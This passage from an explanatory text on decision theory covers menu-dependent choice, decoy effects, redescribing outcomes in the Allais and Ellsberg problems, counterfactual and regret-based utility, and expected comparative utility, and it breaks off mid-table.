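One defence of contraction consistency is that it was meant only for menu changes that give the agent no information about the options. This answers the steak example but not the cake example, where the guest learns nothing new about any slice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* also raises doubts about whether we can identify the cases where the condition applies without relying on a criterion of the same type.

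### When it matters who chooses

Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, extends Sen's examples with a dinner guest called Mike, who feels like eating an apple.

| Situation | What Mike does |
|---|---|
| There are two apples on the plate | Takes one |
| The host hands him the last apple | Accepts it |
| The last apple is on the plate | Takes nothing |
| A drunken guest hands him the last apple, yelling "to hell with good manners" | Declines it |

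In the last three situations Mike can end up with either an apple or nothing, but he doesn't always choose the same way. A separate ranking for each menu is therefore not enough to explain his behaviour. We also have to know who picked out the apple for him, and how.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that people can reasonably care about the process of choice, including who chooses. He distinguished culmination outcomes from comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is what a person ends up with, such as an apple. A comprehensive outcome also includes how the person came to have it, such as by taking the last apple themselves.

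Mike prefers an apple to nothing if we hold the process fixed, so he would be pleased if the last apple simply appeared in his hand. Over comprehensive outcomes, which include the process, he prefers getting the last apple from his host to having nothing, and prefers having nothing to taking the last apple himself. This ranking is consistent. Economists who look only at culmination outcomes will think his preference between an apple and nothing is inconsistent, and some have replied that these economists misdescribed his options.

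Sen gives reputation as one reason for such preferences. If Mike worries only about what the other guests will think of him, he will take the last apple when he is alone in the room. Their opinion of him is a later consequence of his choice, and an ordinary utility function could include it in the outcome. But if he thinks taking the last apple is wrong, he will leave it whether or not anyone is watching, and no later consequence explains his choice.

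### Sen's theorems on maximising

Someone has menu-independent preferences if she ranks the options on every menu in the same order as in a single ranking of all the options. Her choices are menu-independent if some fixed ranking would produce them all. Sen (1997) shows that menu-independent preferences lead to menu-independent choices, but not the other way round.

The first half holds because the ranking behind her preferences also produces her choices. For the second half, we need only one example of someone whose preferences depend on the menu but whose choices fit a fixed ranking. Suppose she ranks an apple first, a banana second and a cherry third when all three are available, but prefers the cherry to the banana when there is no apple. She picks the apple whenever she can, and otherwise picks the cherry if there is one, so the fixed ranking of apple, cherry, banana predicts every choice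 she makes. Her choices don't show that her preference between the banana and the cherry depends on whether there is an apple, because they reveal only her top-ranked option from each menu.

Another of Sen's results concerns choosing when no option is best. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and maximal if nothing else on the menu is better. An option can be maximal without being optimal when a person can't compare it with another option. For example, someone may be unable to say whether a teaching job is better than a nursing job, worse, or equally good. If these are her only options, neither job is optimal, but both are maximal. If she has to accept one, she can take either without choosing something worse than an available alternative.

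Jullien summarises the result as saying that a person with menu-dependent preferences may be able to maximise even where she can't optimise. She can start with any option on a finite menu and move to a better one whenever there is one. If her preferences contain no cycles, she never returns to an option she has left, so she must eventually stop at an option that nothing else on the menu is better than. This argument doesn't require her to compare every pair of options. It also uses only her ranking of the menu in front of her, so it still holds if she would rank a different menu differently.

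Incomplete preferences also cause some irregular choices without any menu dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person who has fixed preferences without cycles and picks any maximal option satisfies contraction consistency. But she may violate the companion condition, which says that if two options are both acceptable choices on a small menu, then on a larger menu either both are acceptable or neither is. Suppose she is offered a third job, identical to the nursing job but with slightly better pay. She would now turn down the original nursing job, but she may still be willing to take the teaching job, because she can't compare it with either of the others.

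The third result, due to Sen, is that a suitable ranking for each menu can reproduce the choices of someone who follows a self-imposed constraint. For example, a man might prefer apples to pears but never take the last fruit of its type. He takes a pear when a tray has several pears and one apple, but takes an apple when there are two.

To construct the ranking, we keep his order for the permitted options and put all the forbidden ones below them, so the highest-ranked option is always the best one his rule allows. This puts pears above the apple on the tray with one apple, and apples above pears on the tray with two. The construction works for any rule that leaves him something to choose, but the ranking changes when the rule forbids different things. The ranking also doesn't describe what he likes, because he would still rather eat an apple even when it is ranked last.

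### Can whoever controls the menu exploit the chooser?

The host at the tea party can influence which slice of cake the guest takes. If she wants him to take the 120 g slice instead of the 80 g slice, she can add one of 160 g. If she wants to save cake, she can offer him the 160 g slice first and, when he declines it, let him choose between the other two. He then takes the 80 g slice, although he would have taken the 120 g slice if he had seen all three together. Rubinstein and Salant point out that when choices violate contraction consistency, the order in which a person faces the options can change the result.

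This seems to make the guest irrational by the standard that *Rational choice* proposes, on which a series of decisions should never lead a person to something she would not have picked directly from everything on offer. The standard allows some violations of contraction consistency. For example, it allows a guest to accept either the 80 g or the 120 g slice from a plate of three, but only the 80 g slice from a plate of two. However the host arranges the slices, this guest will end up with one he would have accepted from the full plate, whereas the guest who wants only the 120 g slice might not.

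The paper's example is a drinker who would choose one glass of wine if she could have none, one or two, but who takes the larger amount whenever she has only two options. At a party, the host offers her a glass and, if she accepts it, a second. She will end up with either no wine or two glasses. If she can foresee this, she would pay beforehand to have someone limit her to one glass, even though she would always be free to stop at one.

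The drinker frustrates her own aims, but the guest may not. If he feels that declining the 160 g slice was polite enough, he will take the 120 g slice next, and the host's trick fails. If he instead minds taking the largest slice still on the plate, the host has taken away the option he wanted, the 120 g slice with a larger one beside it. He is then worse off than if he had seen all three slices together, but because of what the host did, not because his choices conflict. He would frustrate his own aims only if he cared about nothing except the size of his slice, and in that case manners couldn't explain his choices.

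The host could also try the trader's scheme described earlier. She would charge the guest 10 cents to exchange his 120 g slice for the 80 g one whenever she removes the 160 g slice, and another 10 cents to change back whenever she returns it. For this to work, he has to keep applying his rule to a slice he has already taken and consider each exchange without expecting the next.

However, a seller can profit from him with a single change to the menu. A café that adds an enormous cup of coffee may sell him a medium cup when he would otherwise have bought a small one. This can work even if he knows why the café added it, because he was avoiding the medium cup for being the largest, and it no longer is.

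The restaurant customer is vulnerable in a different way, because a bad restaurant can add frog's legs to its menu to sell steak. But she can protect herself by asking who wrote the menu and why. With the utilities above, she should order steak only if she still thinks the restaurant is more likely to be good than bad.

### The attraction effect

Marketing researchers have studied a kind of menu dependence that seems harder to justify. In the camera experiment described earlier, adding an inferior third camera raised camera B's share by 16 points. This is an example of the attraction effect, in which a clearly inferior option, or decoy, draws people towards the option that dominates it.

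In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an inferior option to a menu can make people more likely to choose one of the options already on it. They had about 150 students choose among products in six categories, including cars, beers and restaurants. They described each product by two attributes, such as price and quality, and each of two competing products was better on one attribute. They then added a decoy that was inferior to one of these products but not to the other. On average, the share of students who chose the product that dominated the decoy rose by several percentage points. Most models of choice at the time ruled out such an increase.

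The effect proved less general than many researchers had supposed. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported many experiments in which it appeared when numbers described the products, but usually disappeared when people saw pictures of the products or experienced them. That year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 succeeded reliably. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy can work only if people notice that it is inferior and don't already have a strong preference between the other two options.

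That reply is a reasonable account of the mechanism, but it implies that the effect needs fairly special conditions. In a large 2021 study of choices among films, Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett found an effect of about zero. Participants in the camera experiment saw both attributes described with numbers, so the 16-point shift is weak evidence about what people do when they can pick up and try the cameras.

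Even where the effect is real, it could be reasonable. Someone who knows little about cameras may be unsure whether the difference between 6 and 9 megapixels is large, and may treat the third camera as evidence of what is normal. But this evidence is poor if an experimenter or a shop chose the third camera to influence her. If she already knows how much she values each attribute, she learns nothing useful about A or B from the decoy.

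Shortcuts can also make choices depend on the menu. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first eliminates any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, and then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose she would choose a three-star hotel at $120 over a two-star hotel at $60. Adding a four-star hotel at $110 eliminates the three-star one. If her rule favours the two-star hotel over the four-star one, the addition changes her choice from the three-star hotel to the two-star one.

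Eliminating the three-star hotel was sensible. The problem is that she prefers two stars to four, four to three, and three to two. If her preferences did not form a cycle, and she always preferred a hotel with more stars and a lower price, eliminating inferior hotels would save time without changing her final choice.

An observer can test whether someone uses this procedure. The test applies if adding an option makes a person switch from her original choice to something other than the new option. If she uses the procedure, she never makes her original choice when the new option is available. The cake guest fails this test. Adding the 160 g slice makes him switch from 80 g to 120 g, but he would take the 80 g slice if the only alternative were 160 g. So although his choices are systematic, he isn't eliminating inferior slices.

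We can't always tell from choices alone whether a person has a good reason or has made a mistake. A shopper who picks camera A from a menu of two and camera B from a menu of three shows the same pattern as the guest with his cake. *Rational choice* uses a test from the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, who regards behaviour as irrational if we could hope to change it by explaining the theory to the person. If we explain contraction consistency to the guest, he can reply that he doesn't like to take the largest slice. The shopper may have no such reply once she learns that adding a camera she never wanted changed her choice.

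## Describing outcomes so as to include the context

When preferences seem to depend on the context, the description of the outcomes may be incomplete. A defender of context-free utility can include whatever the person cares about in the outcome, then give that fuller outcome a single utility. According to the economist Franz Dietrich, Savage's ideal was that outcomes should capture everything that ultimately matters. This defence, known as redescription, is popular among philosophers but much less so among economists.

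### The Allais choices

The best-known test of redescription is Allais's pair of choices, described earlier with small prizes. Allais used prizes of 100 million and 500 million French francs, which later writers often change to $1 million and $5 million. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
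| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Allais thought a reasonable person could prefer A to B and D to C. A makes her a millionaire for certain, and she may not want to risk that for a chance at $5 million. With C or D she will probably get nothing anyway, so she may accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower in return for a much larger prize.

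As with the smaller prizes, no utilities for the sums of money fit both preferences. If she prefers A to B, then

u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.01 × u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0).

If she prefers D to C, the same subtraction with 0.89 × u($0) gives the opposite inequality. The table shows the source of the conflict. A and B pay the same as each other on balls 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so under Savage's postulate P2 she should ignore those balls. On the other eleven balls, A is identical to C and B to D.

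A defender can remove the conflict by distinguishing two ways of getting nothing. If she picks B and draws ball 11, she gets nothing after turning down a certain million. If she picks D and draws the same ball, she just gets nothing. Suppose plain nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 10, $5 million has 12, and nothing after turning down a certain million has −20. Then A is worth 10 and B is worth 1.2 + 8.9 − 0.2 = 9.9, while C is worth 1.1 and D is worth 1.2, so she maximises expected utility by picking A over B and D over C.

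Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that this redescription is incomplete because it changes only the outcome on ball 11. Someone who picks A and then sees ball 7 drawn has also missed out on $5 million, and she might mind that too. Once we add all such feelings, we need a theory of how they combine before we can say what she will choose.

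They try this with disappointment, using a theory that the decision analyst David Bell published in 1988. It reduces a prize's utility according to how far the prize falls below the gamble's average payout. B pays $1.39 million on average and D pays $0.5 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing with B than with D. The theory can therefore reproduce Allais's preferences, but it makes the value of winning nothing on ball 11 depend on what the other balls would have paid, so it violates P2 as a theory of gambles for money. Most theories of regret, however, satisfy P2 and so can't reproduce the preferences.

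P2 is still true of the redescribed outcomes, as a defender could point out, but only because it no longer applies to the example. A million dollars from B falls $390,000 short of the average payout, so it is now a different outcome from a million dollars from A. P2 applies only to acts that share some outcomes, and the two gambles now share none on balls 12 to 100.

### Neumann's reply to Sen

Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, gives a similar reply to Sen's example of the guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. He argues that Sen's descriptions leave out features the guest needs to apply his rule. If we describe the slices by their rank in size, the guest picks "second-largest" from both plates, and his choices satisfy contraction consistency. Neumann allows only non-normative features into the description. "Second-largest" is allowed because anyone with scales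 can check it, but "polite" is not.

This reply is better than the corresponding one for Allais, because contraction consistency still rules something out. "Second-largest" and "largest" are on both plates, so a guest who took the second-largest slice from three and the largest from two would violate it. However, the guest presumably also cares how much cake he gets. If we put the weights back into the descriptions, "120 g and second-largest" is on one plate and "120 g and largest" is on the other. The plates then have no slice in common, so contraction consistency is satisfied trivially. Baccelli and Mongin find the same triviality in several more elaborate treatments of Sen's examples.

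### The emptiness objection

If outcomes can include anything, they can include the whole menu. Write (*x*, S) for getting *x* when the menu was S, and define

u(*x*, S) = 1 if the person chooses *x* from S, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever she chooses, she maximises this function, even if her preferences form a cycle. If she picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, "tea when the alternative was coffee" gets a 1 and "tea when the alternative was juice" gets a 0. Each pair (*x*, S) belongs to only one menu, so no two of her choices can conflict. But we can't use the function to predict her choices, because we can't assign the utilities for a menu until she has chosen from it.

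People raised this objection soon after the first attempts to redescribe the Allais choices. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that the theory's new flexibility had a drawback, since "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, the theory is empty both as a description of behaviour and as a guide to it.

Very detailed descriptions also make utilities hard to measure. In *Objects of revealed preference*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone who picks an apple over a banana. She may like apples better, want to leave the banana for him, prefer whatever is on the left, or even prefer taking apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. To avoid prejudging what she cares about, we have to include all of this in the description. But then she never faces the same option twice, so we can't build up a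 ranking from her choices. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods, which misrepresents anyone who cares what is left for others. Schwarz knows of no good solution.

He nevertheless accepts that any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility theory. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he argues that this is as it should be, because for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. He thinks the dispute is largely verbal, since economists want a utility function over goods from which they can derive laws of supply and demand, while philosophers want a general account of how to pursue any goals given one's beliefs.

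On this view the theory still rules out some patterns of choice, but only once we know what the person wants. If the tea drinker cares only about which drink she gets, and her tastes are stable, her cycle of choices serves her badly. The function u(*x*, S) does not justify those choices, because it misstates her goals. So a redescription needs support from something other than the choices it is meant to explain.

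### Broome's restriction and its rivals

In 1991, the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by distinguishing two outcomes if and only if the difference between them could give a rational person grounds for preferring one. Unless the alternative gives the drinker some reason to care, "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was juice" are the same outcome, and her cyclic preferences still violate transitivity.

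To apply Broome's rule, we need to know what it is rational to care about. Suppose one critic thinks it is foolish to mind having turned down a guaranteed million if the decision was sensible at the time. For her, getting nothing after choosing B is the same outcome as getting nothing after choosing D, so Allais's preferences are irrational. Another critic thinks it is reasonable to mind, so he counts these as two different outcomes and finds nothing wrong with the preferences. The critics accept the same axioms and consider the same choices, but they disagree about a question of value that the axioms don't settle.

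Broome's rule therefore brings in substantive claims about value, unless we read "rational" very weakly. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the word could mean only that a preference coheres with the person's other desires and beliefs. But then almost any odd preference counts as rational, and the rule excludes very little. If the desires themselves must be justified, we have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at this tea party, and perhaps what justifies politeness in general. Having to answer such questions is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that decision theory could stay neutral about goals.

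A reason that could justify a choice may also differ from the agent's actual reason. Politeness could justify a guest in taking the smaller slice, but perhaps he only misjudged the sizes. The philosopher James Dreier raised this objection and suggested distinguishing outcomes only where the agent herself has a preference between them. We can ask the guest whether he minds taking the largest slice. Baccelli and Mongin prefer this rule to Broome's, but they doubt that asking would work as well for the Allais choices. Someone may say that she avoided B because she would have regretted it, without agreeing that winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without regret are different outcomes.

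Schwarz objects to Broome's rule because of what it implies about people with irrational desires. Suppose a woman prefers banknotes with odd serial numbers and pays a cent to swap an even-numbered $10 note for an odd-numbered one. If rationality requires indifference between the notes, Broome's rule gives them the same utility, so she fails to maximise expected utility by paying the cent. Schwarz would say that she acts correctly on an irrational desire. His description seems more accurate, because explaining expected utility to her would not change her mind about the notes. But we then need another theory to explain what is wrong with her desire.

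### A more successful redescription

Baccelli and Mongin think a redescription should connect with a worked-out theory. They find this most promising for a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In a simple version, an urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests they think red is more probable than black, and the second suggests the reverse.

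We can treat each possible make-up of the urn as a state, and a chance of winning as an outcome. A bet on red then yields a 1/3 chance in every state, while a bet on black yields 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on the state. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 1/4 to two black balls, 1/2 to one black and one yellow, and 1/4 to two yellow, and that a chance *p* of winning is worth √*p* to her.

| Bet | Chance of winning (two black, one of each, two yellow) | Expected value |
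|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.49 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.82 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.80 |

She prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as Ellsberg described. The same curve commits her to particular choices about other urns, so we can test this explanation on new cases, which we could not do with u(*x*, S). But this redescription changes the states as well as the outcomes, and she no longer meets the requirement of ordinary expected utility theory that she value chances of winning in proportion to their size.

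### When what might have happened matters

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, think that Broome's approach leaves too much unexplained. One of their examples comes from the economist Peter Diamond. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to it. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin instead of just choosing one of them. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the expected utility of tossing the coin is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which can't be greater than both.

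Broome can add fairness to the outcome, just as he can add regret in the Allais case. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that we still need to know what makes the coin toss fair. They also think that in both cases the value of what happens depends on what would have happened otherwise, and that using separate labels hides this similarity.

One proposal extends the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, which assigns desirabilities to propositions, by adding conditional propositions such as "if the coin had landed tails, Bob would have got the kidney". An agent then evaluates combinations of what actually happens and what would have happened under various suppositions. Suppose we can either give a kidney to Ann outright or toss a fair coin to decide between her and Bob. The desirability of either patient getting it is 8 if the other never had a chance, and 10 if the other would have got it had the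 coin landed differently. Giving it to Ann outright therefore has a desirability of 8, and tossing the coin has a desirability of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. This description needs no separate label for fairness, because the conditional already records that the loser had a chance.

Many defenders of expected utility would reject this. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1952 that since a coin can't land both heads and tails, what happens on heads should not "contaminate" our evaluation of what happens on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters, from separability, the general form of P2, which says that when comparing two prospects, we can ignore any states where they have the same result. Neither implies the other. Given the rest of Jeffrey's theory, a desirability function is an expected utility function only if both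 hold, and Bradley and Stefánsson deny that rationality requires either.

Jeffrey's framework also avoids the problem of impossible constant acts. In Savage's theory, some act would have to yield "Ann gets the kidney, though Bob would have got it on tails" whichever way the coin lands. Broome recognised that his refined outcomes conflict with an assumption of this kind, which isn't part of Jeffrey's theory.

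Bradley and Stefánsson answer part of the emptiness objection, because their axioms constrain an agent's preferences among all these propositions at once. But the axioms don't determine which conditionals she should care about. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that a full explanation would have to include why what might have happened can have moral value, so the question raised by Broome's rule remains.

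Statisticians have recently had a similar argument about medical and legal decisions. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagined a choice between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and the other with a 1/7 chance. They showed that someone whose utility depends on what would have happened in the other game may choose the more dangerous game, and concluded that such utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

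*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) applies the same numbers to a judge's decision about bail. Suppose 1/6 of defendants would be rearrested if released, and 1/7 if required to pay bail. If the two results are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 6 cases out of 42 and causes one in 5 out of 42. Suppose also that the judge gives a rearrest that bail prevents half the weight of one that bail causes. The judge then compares 0.5 × 6 = 3 with 5, and releases the defendant. This seems defensible for a judge who is wary of coercion, though it would be absurd in Russian roulette.

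Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when outcomes include what would have happened under each alternative. Violations can appear when outcomes include only what actually happened. The judge would find it hard to apply this fuller description, because nobody observes what the same defendant would have done under both decisions. The example also relies heavily on the assumption that the two results are independent, which data on rearrests can't confirm.

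### Dietrich and List's model

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, distinguish an option from the agent's view of it. In their model, an option has properties in a context. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as being a big fruit, and some belong to the context, such as there being chocolate in the basket. Others relate the two, such as not being the last fruit of its kind.

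Let P(*x*, K) be the set of properties that option *x* has in context K, and let M(K) be the set of properties that motivate the agent there. She sees *x* as the bundle of properties in both sets:

*x*ₖ = P(*x*, K) ∩ M(K)

The same ranking of bundles then determines her choice in every context. M(K), what motivates her in context K, can change only when the contexts differ in some property that the modeller has listed, so we can't invent a change of motive just to explain an awkward choice.

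Their example is a dinner party where four guests choose from a basket of fruit.

| Guest | What motivates the guest | Two small apples and a big banana | The same, plus a small chocolate-covered pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | Not taking the last of a kind, then size | An apple | An apple |
| Coco | Size, but only when he smells chocolate | Any fruit | Banana |
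| William | The same as Pauline, but only size when he smells chocolate | An apple | Banana |

Pauline's motivation is context-related. The same properties always motivate her, but whether a fruit is the last of its kind depends on the basket. Coco's is context-variant, because chocolate changes which properties motivate him, although size is a property of the fruit itself. William's is both. Dietrich and List suggest that context-relatedness often underlies sophisticated behaviour, such as following norms, and context-variance often underlies framing effects and other limits on rationality.

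The model can predict a guest's choices from new baskets. Suppose William is offered two small oranges and a big mango, none of which he has been offered before. He sees each orange as {small, polite} and the mango as {big}, which is how he saw the apples and the banana, so the model predicts that he will take an orange. A ranking of apples, bananas and pears could not predict this, because it doesn't include oranges or mangoes.

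If we write the whole context into the outcome, we can't use a preference observed in one context to predict choices in another. Suppose William takes a big banana over a medium chocolate-covered pear. The smell of chocolate has made him forget his manners, so we learn that he ranks {big} above {medium}. We then offer him a big banana and a medium apple, with no chocolate. Manners matter to him again, but each fruit is the last of its kind, so he sees {big} and {medium} and should take the banana. If we had recorded his earlier preference as "big, with chocolate on offer" over "medium, with chocolate on offer", we could infer nothing from it about his choice from a basket without chocolate.

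Such predictions can fail if the new context has a feature that matters to William but was never present when we observed him. They also depend on which properties we list. If the list includes "being option *x* in context K", every pattern of choice fits, just as with u(*x*, S). Dietrich and List treat the list as a hypothesis about what could plausibly matter to the person, and point out that ordinary choice theory needs a similar hypothesis about what counts as the same option.

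Choices alone may not reveal which kind of context-dependence is involved. Dietrich and List prove that for any explanation with changing motives, there is another with constant motives that yields the same choices. For instance, we could say that the presence of chocolate always matters to Coco, and that he ranks fruits by size only in bundles that include chocolate. To decide between explanations, Dietrich and List suggest considering simplicity and evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their reasons.

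Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, likes the general approach but complains that Dietrich and List don't explain what makes a property motivating. Suppose someone picks coffee over peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee is in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which she cares only about the colour of the cup predicts the same choice. Swapping the cups would expose the mistake, so this is less of a problem for prediction than for the claim that the model identifies her reasons. If we define the motivating properties as her reasons, we can't use them to explain what a reason is.

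Schwarz also questions how much the changing motives explain. Menu dependence can be explained without them, as Pauline's case shows. Explaining framing effects might require them, but "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" would then have to count as different properties, even though every food that has one has the other. Dietrich and List allow this. Schwarz replies that an outcome may then no longer determine which properties it has, even when we know which ones matter.

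He also objects that the model covers only one kind of reason. A walker may say that she is carrying an umbrella because it is raining. But what she likes about the outcome is being dry, and the rain is a reason only because it makes the umbrella a means to that. Dietrich and List model what she ultimately values, but leave out the facts that connect her values to her options.

### One act under two descriptions

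These facts also matter when a person doesn't know that two descriptions refer to the same act. The philosopher Paul Weirich argues that an option's utility depends on how we specify it, even for an agent who reasons perfectly and lacks only empirical information.

In an example adapted from Schwarz, a thirsty woman knows that one of two cups holds water and the other petrol, but not which. Drinking water has a utility of 10 for her, and drinking petrol has a utility of −90. The water is in fact in the left cup, so "drink the water" and "drink from the left cup" specify the same act. But the first has a utility of 10, and the second has a utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40. The difference does not come from a mistake in her reasoning, because she could not work out where the water is by reasoning alone.

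Her case differs from most framing effects. A perfect reasoner would see that losing a $40 ticket costs the same as losing $40 in cash, so the wording should not affect that reasoner's choice. But reasoning alone cannot show her that the left cup holds the water. Weirich takes the standard laws of utility to assume that an option's utility covers everything that matters about the option and is accessible to the agent. He rewrites the laws to apply to options under particular specifications, with the standard laws as a special case.

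The woman still needs to know which specification to use. Schwarz suggests that the description of an act must be compatible with every state she thinks possible. "Drink the water" rules out the possibility that the left cup holds petrol, so she can't use it to work out what drinking from that cup would lead to. "Drink from the left cup" allows both possibilities and gives the sensible answer that she shouldn't drink from it. The utilities of the outcomes stay at 10 and −90, so Weirich's claim is compatible with a context-free utility function for outcomes. But there may not always be a suitable description of the act. If she gives some small probability to her arms having just become paralysed, "Drink from the left cup" is also incompatible with a state she thinks possible, because she couldn't drink from the cup in that state.

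## Scoring an act against its alternatives

Someone who cares about the options she passes up can include them in her description of the outcome. Alternatively, she can leave the outcomes and their utilities alone and score each act by how well it does against the other acts in each state. The most familiar scores of this kind measure regret.

### Regret as a gap in utility

The regret of an act in a given state is the utility of the best act available in that state minus the utility of the act itself. Suppose a woman planning a day out thinks sun and rain are equally likely.

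| | Sun (1/2) | Rain (1/2) | Expected utility | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Museum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

If she goes to the beach and it rains, her regret is 5, because the museum would have been worth 5 and the beach is worth 0. If she goes to the museum and the sun shines, her regret is 9 − 5 = 4.

The museum has both the higher expected utility and the lower expected regret, and this is no coincidence. Let m(*s*) be the utility of the best act in state *s*. The expected regret of an act *a* is then

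Σ P(*s*) × (m(*s*) − u(*a*(*s*))) = Σ P(*s*) × m(*s*) − EU(*a*)

The first term on the right is the same for every act (here, 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7), so the act with the least expected regret is always the one with the most expected utility. This assumes only that the probabilities of the states don't depend on what she chooses.

Adding an option can't change the ranking of the others either. Suppose she could also go sailing, which is worth 15 in sun and −10 in rain. The best possible result in sun rises from 9 to 15, which adds 3 to the expected regret of both the beach and the museum, so the museum stays ahead.

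Savage's 1951 rule of minimax regret is for people who can't assign probabilities. They find the largest regret each act could lead to, and choose the act for which this is smallest. One attraction of the rule is that it ignores losses that no available act would have prevented. Such losses might determine the choice under a rule based only on each act's worst result.

But minimax regret depends on the menu. If the woman can only go to the beach or the museum, the largest regrets are 5 for the beach and 4 for the museum, so she picks the museum. If she can also go sailing, they are 6 for the beach, 10 for the museum and 15 for sailing, so she picks the beach, although she has learned nothing new about the weather, the beach or the museum. This violates contraction consistency, and Chernoff criticised the rule for it in 1954. Adding a dominated act can never have this effect, because regret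 is measured against the best result in each state, and a dominated act never improves on that result.

### Regret as a feeling

In 1982, David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed theories of regret as a feeling that people anticipate when they choose. People feel regret when the other option would have turned out better, and they rejoice when it would have turned out worse. Koch and colleagues use a version of Bell's theory in which getting *x* when the other option would have given *y* has the utility

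*x* + 1 − e^(−λ(*x* − *y*))

where λ is a positive number that sets how quickly regret grows. Regret grows faster than the gap between *x* and *y*, so one large gap matters more than several small ones with the same total. The equivalence with expected utility then fails, and preferences can form a cycle. Consider three acts and three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
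| A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 |

B does better than A by 10 in two of the states, and A does better than B by 20 in the third. These differences cancel out in expected utility, which is 10 for every act. But if a gap of 20 matters more than twice as much as a gap of 10, a person who anticipates regret prefers A to B. For the same reason, she prefers B to C and C to A. Loomes and Sugden accepted such cycles and denied that they make anyone irrational. All three acts offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, though, so her preferences come entirely from how the acts distribute the prizes across the states.

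This sensitivity to gaps can explain choices like those Allais described. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No fixed utilities for money fit both preferences, because the second pair of gambles offers the same prizes as the first at a quarter of the chances.

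Suppose instead that people compare the gaps between payoffs, weighting each gap by the square of its size in thousands of dollars, and that the two gambles in each pair are independent. In the first pair, the risky gamble pays $1,000 more with probability 0.8 and $3,000 less with probability 0.2. It scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in its favour and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 against, so people take the certain $3,000. In the second pair, the $4,000 gamble pays $4,000 more with probability 0.15, $1,000 more with probability 0.05 and $3,000 less with probability 0.2. It scores 0.15 × 16 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.45 in its favour and 1.8 against, so people take it.

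Koch and colleagues find that Bell's formula also fits both choices if λ is at least 0.003. But at that value, missing out on $4,000 produces about 20 times as much regret as missing out on $3,000, which is hard to believe. The explanation also depends on how the gambles' results are related, and it fails for Allais's urn, where one ball determines the result of both gambles. People who read only the chances of each gamble have to imagine how the results are related.

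### Expected comparative utility

Regret compares the best act in a state with itself, so that act always scores zero. Robert (2025), in *The Principles of Rational Choice*, argues that we should compare it with the runner-up. The comparative utility of an act in a state is its utility minus the utility of the best alternative to it. Its expected comparative utility is

ECU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × (u(*a*(*s*)) − r(*a*, *s*))

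where r(*a*, *s*) is the highest utility that any act other than *a* has in state *s*. The same formula appears in Robert's *Expected comparative utility theory* (2024).

Suppose the woman planning a day out can also go to the cinema, which is as good as the museum in rain but worth nothing on a sunny day. The museum weakly dominates the cinema, meaning that it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

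| | Sun (1/2) | Rain (1/2) | Expected utility | ECU without the cinema | ECU with the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Museum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Cinema | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | | −4.5 |

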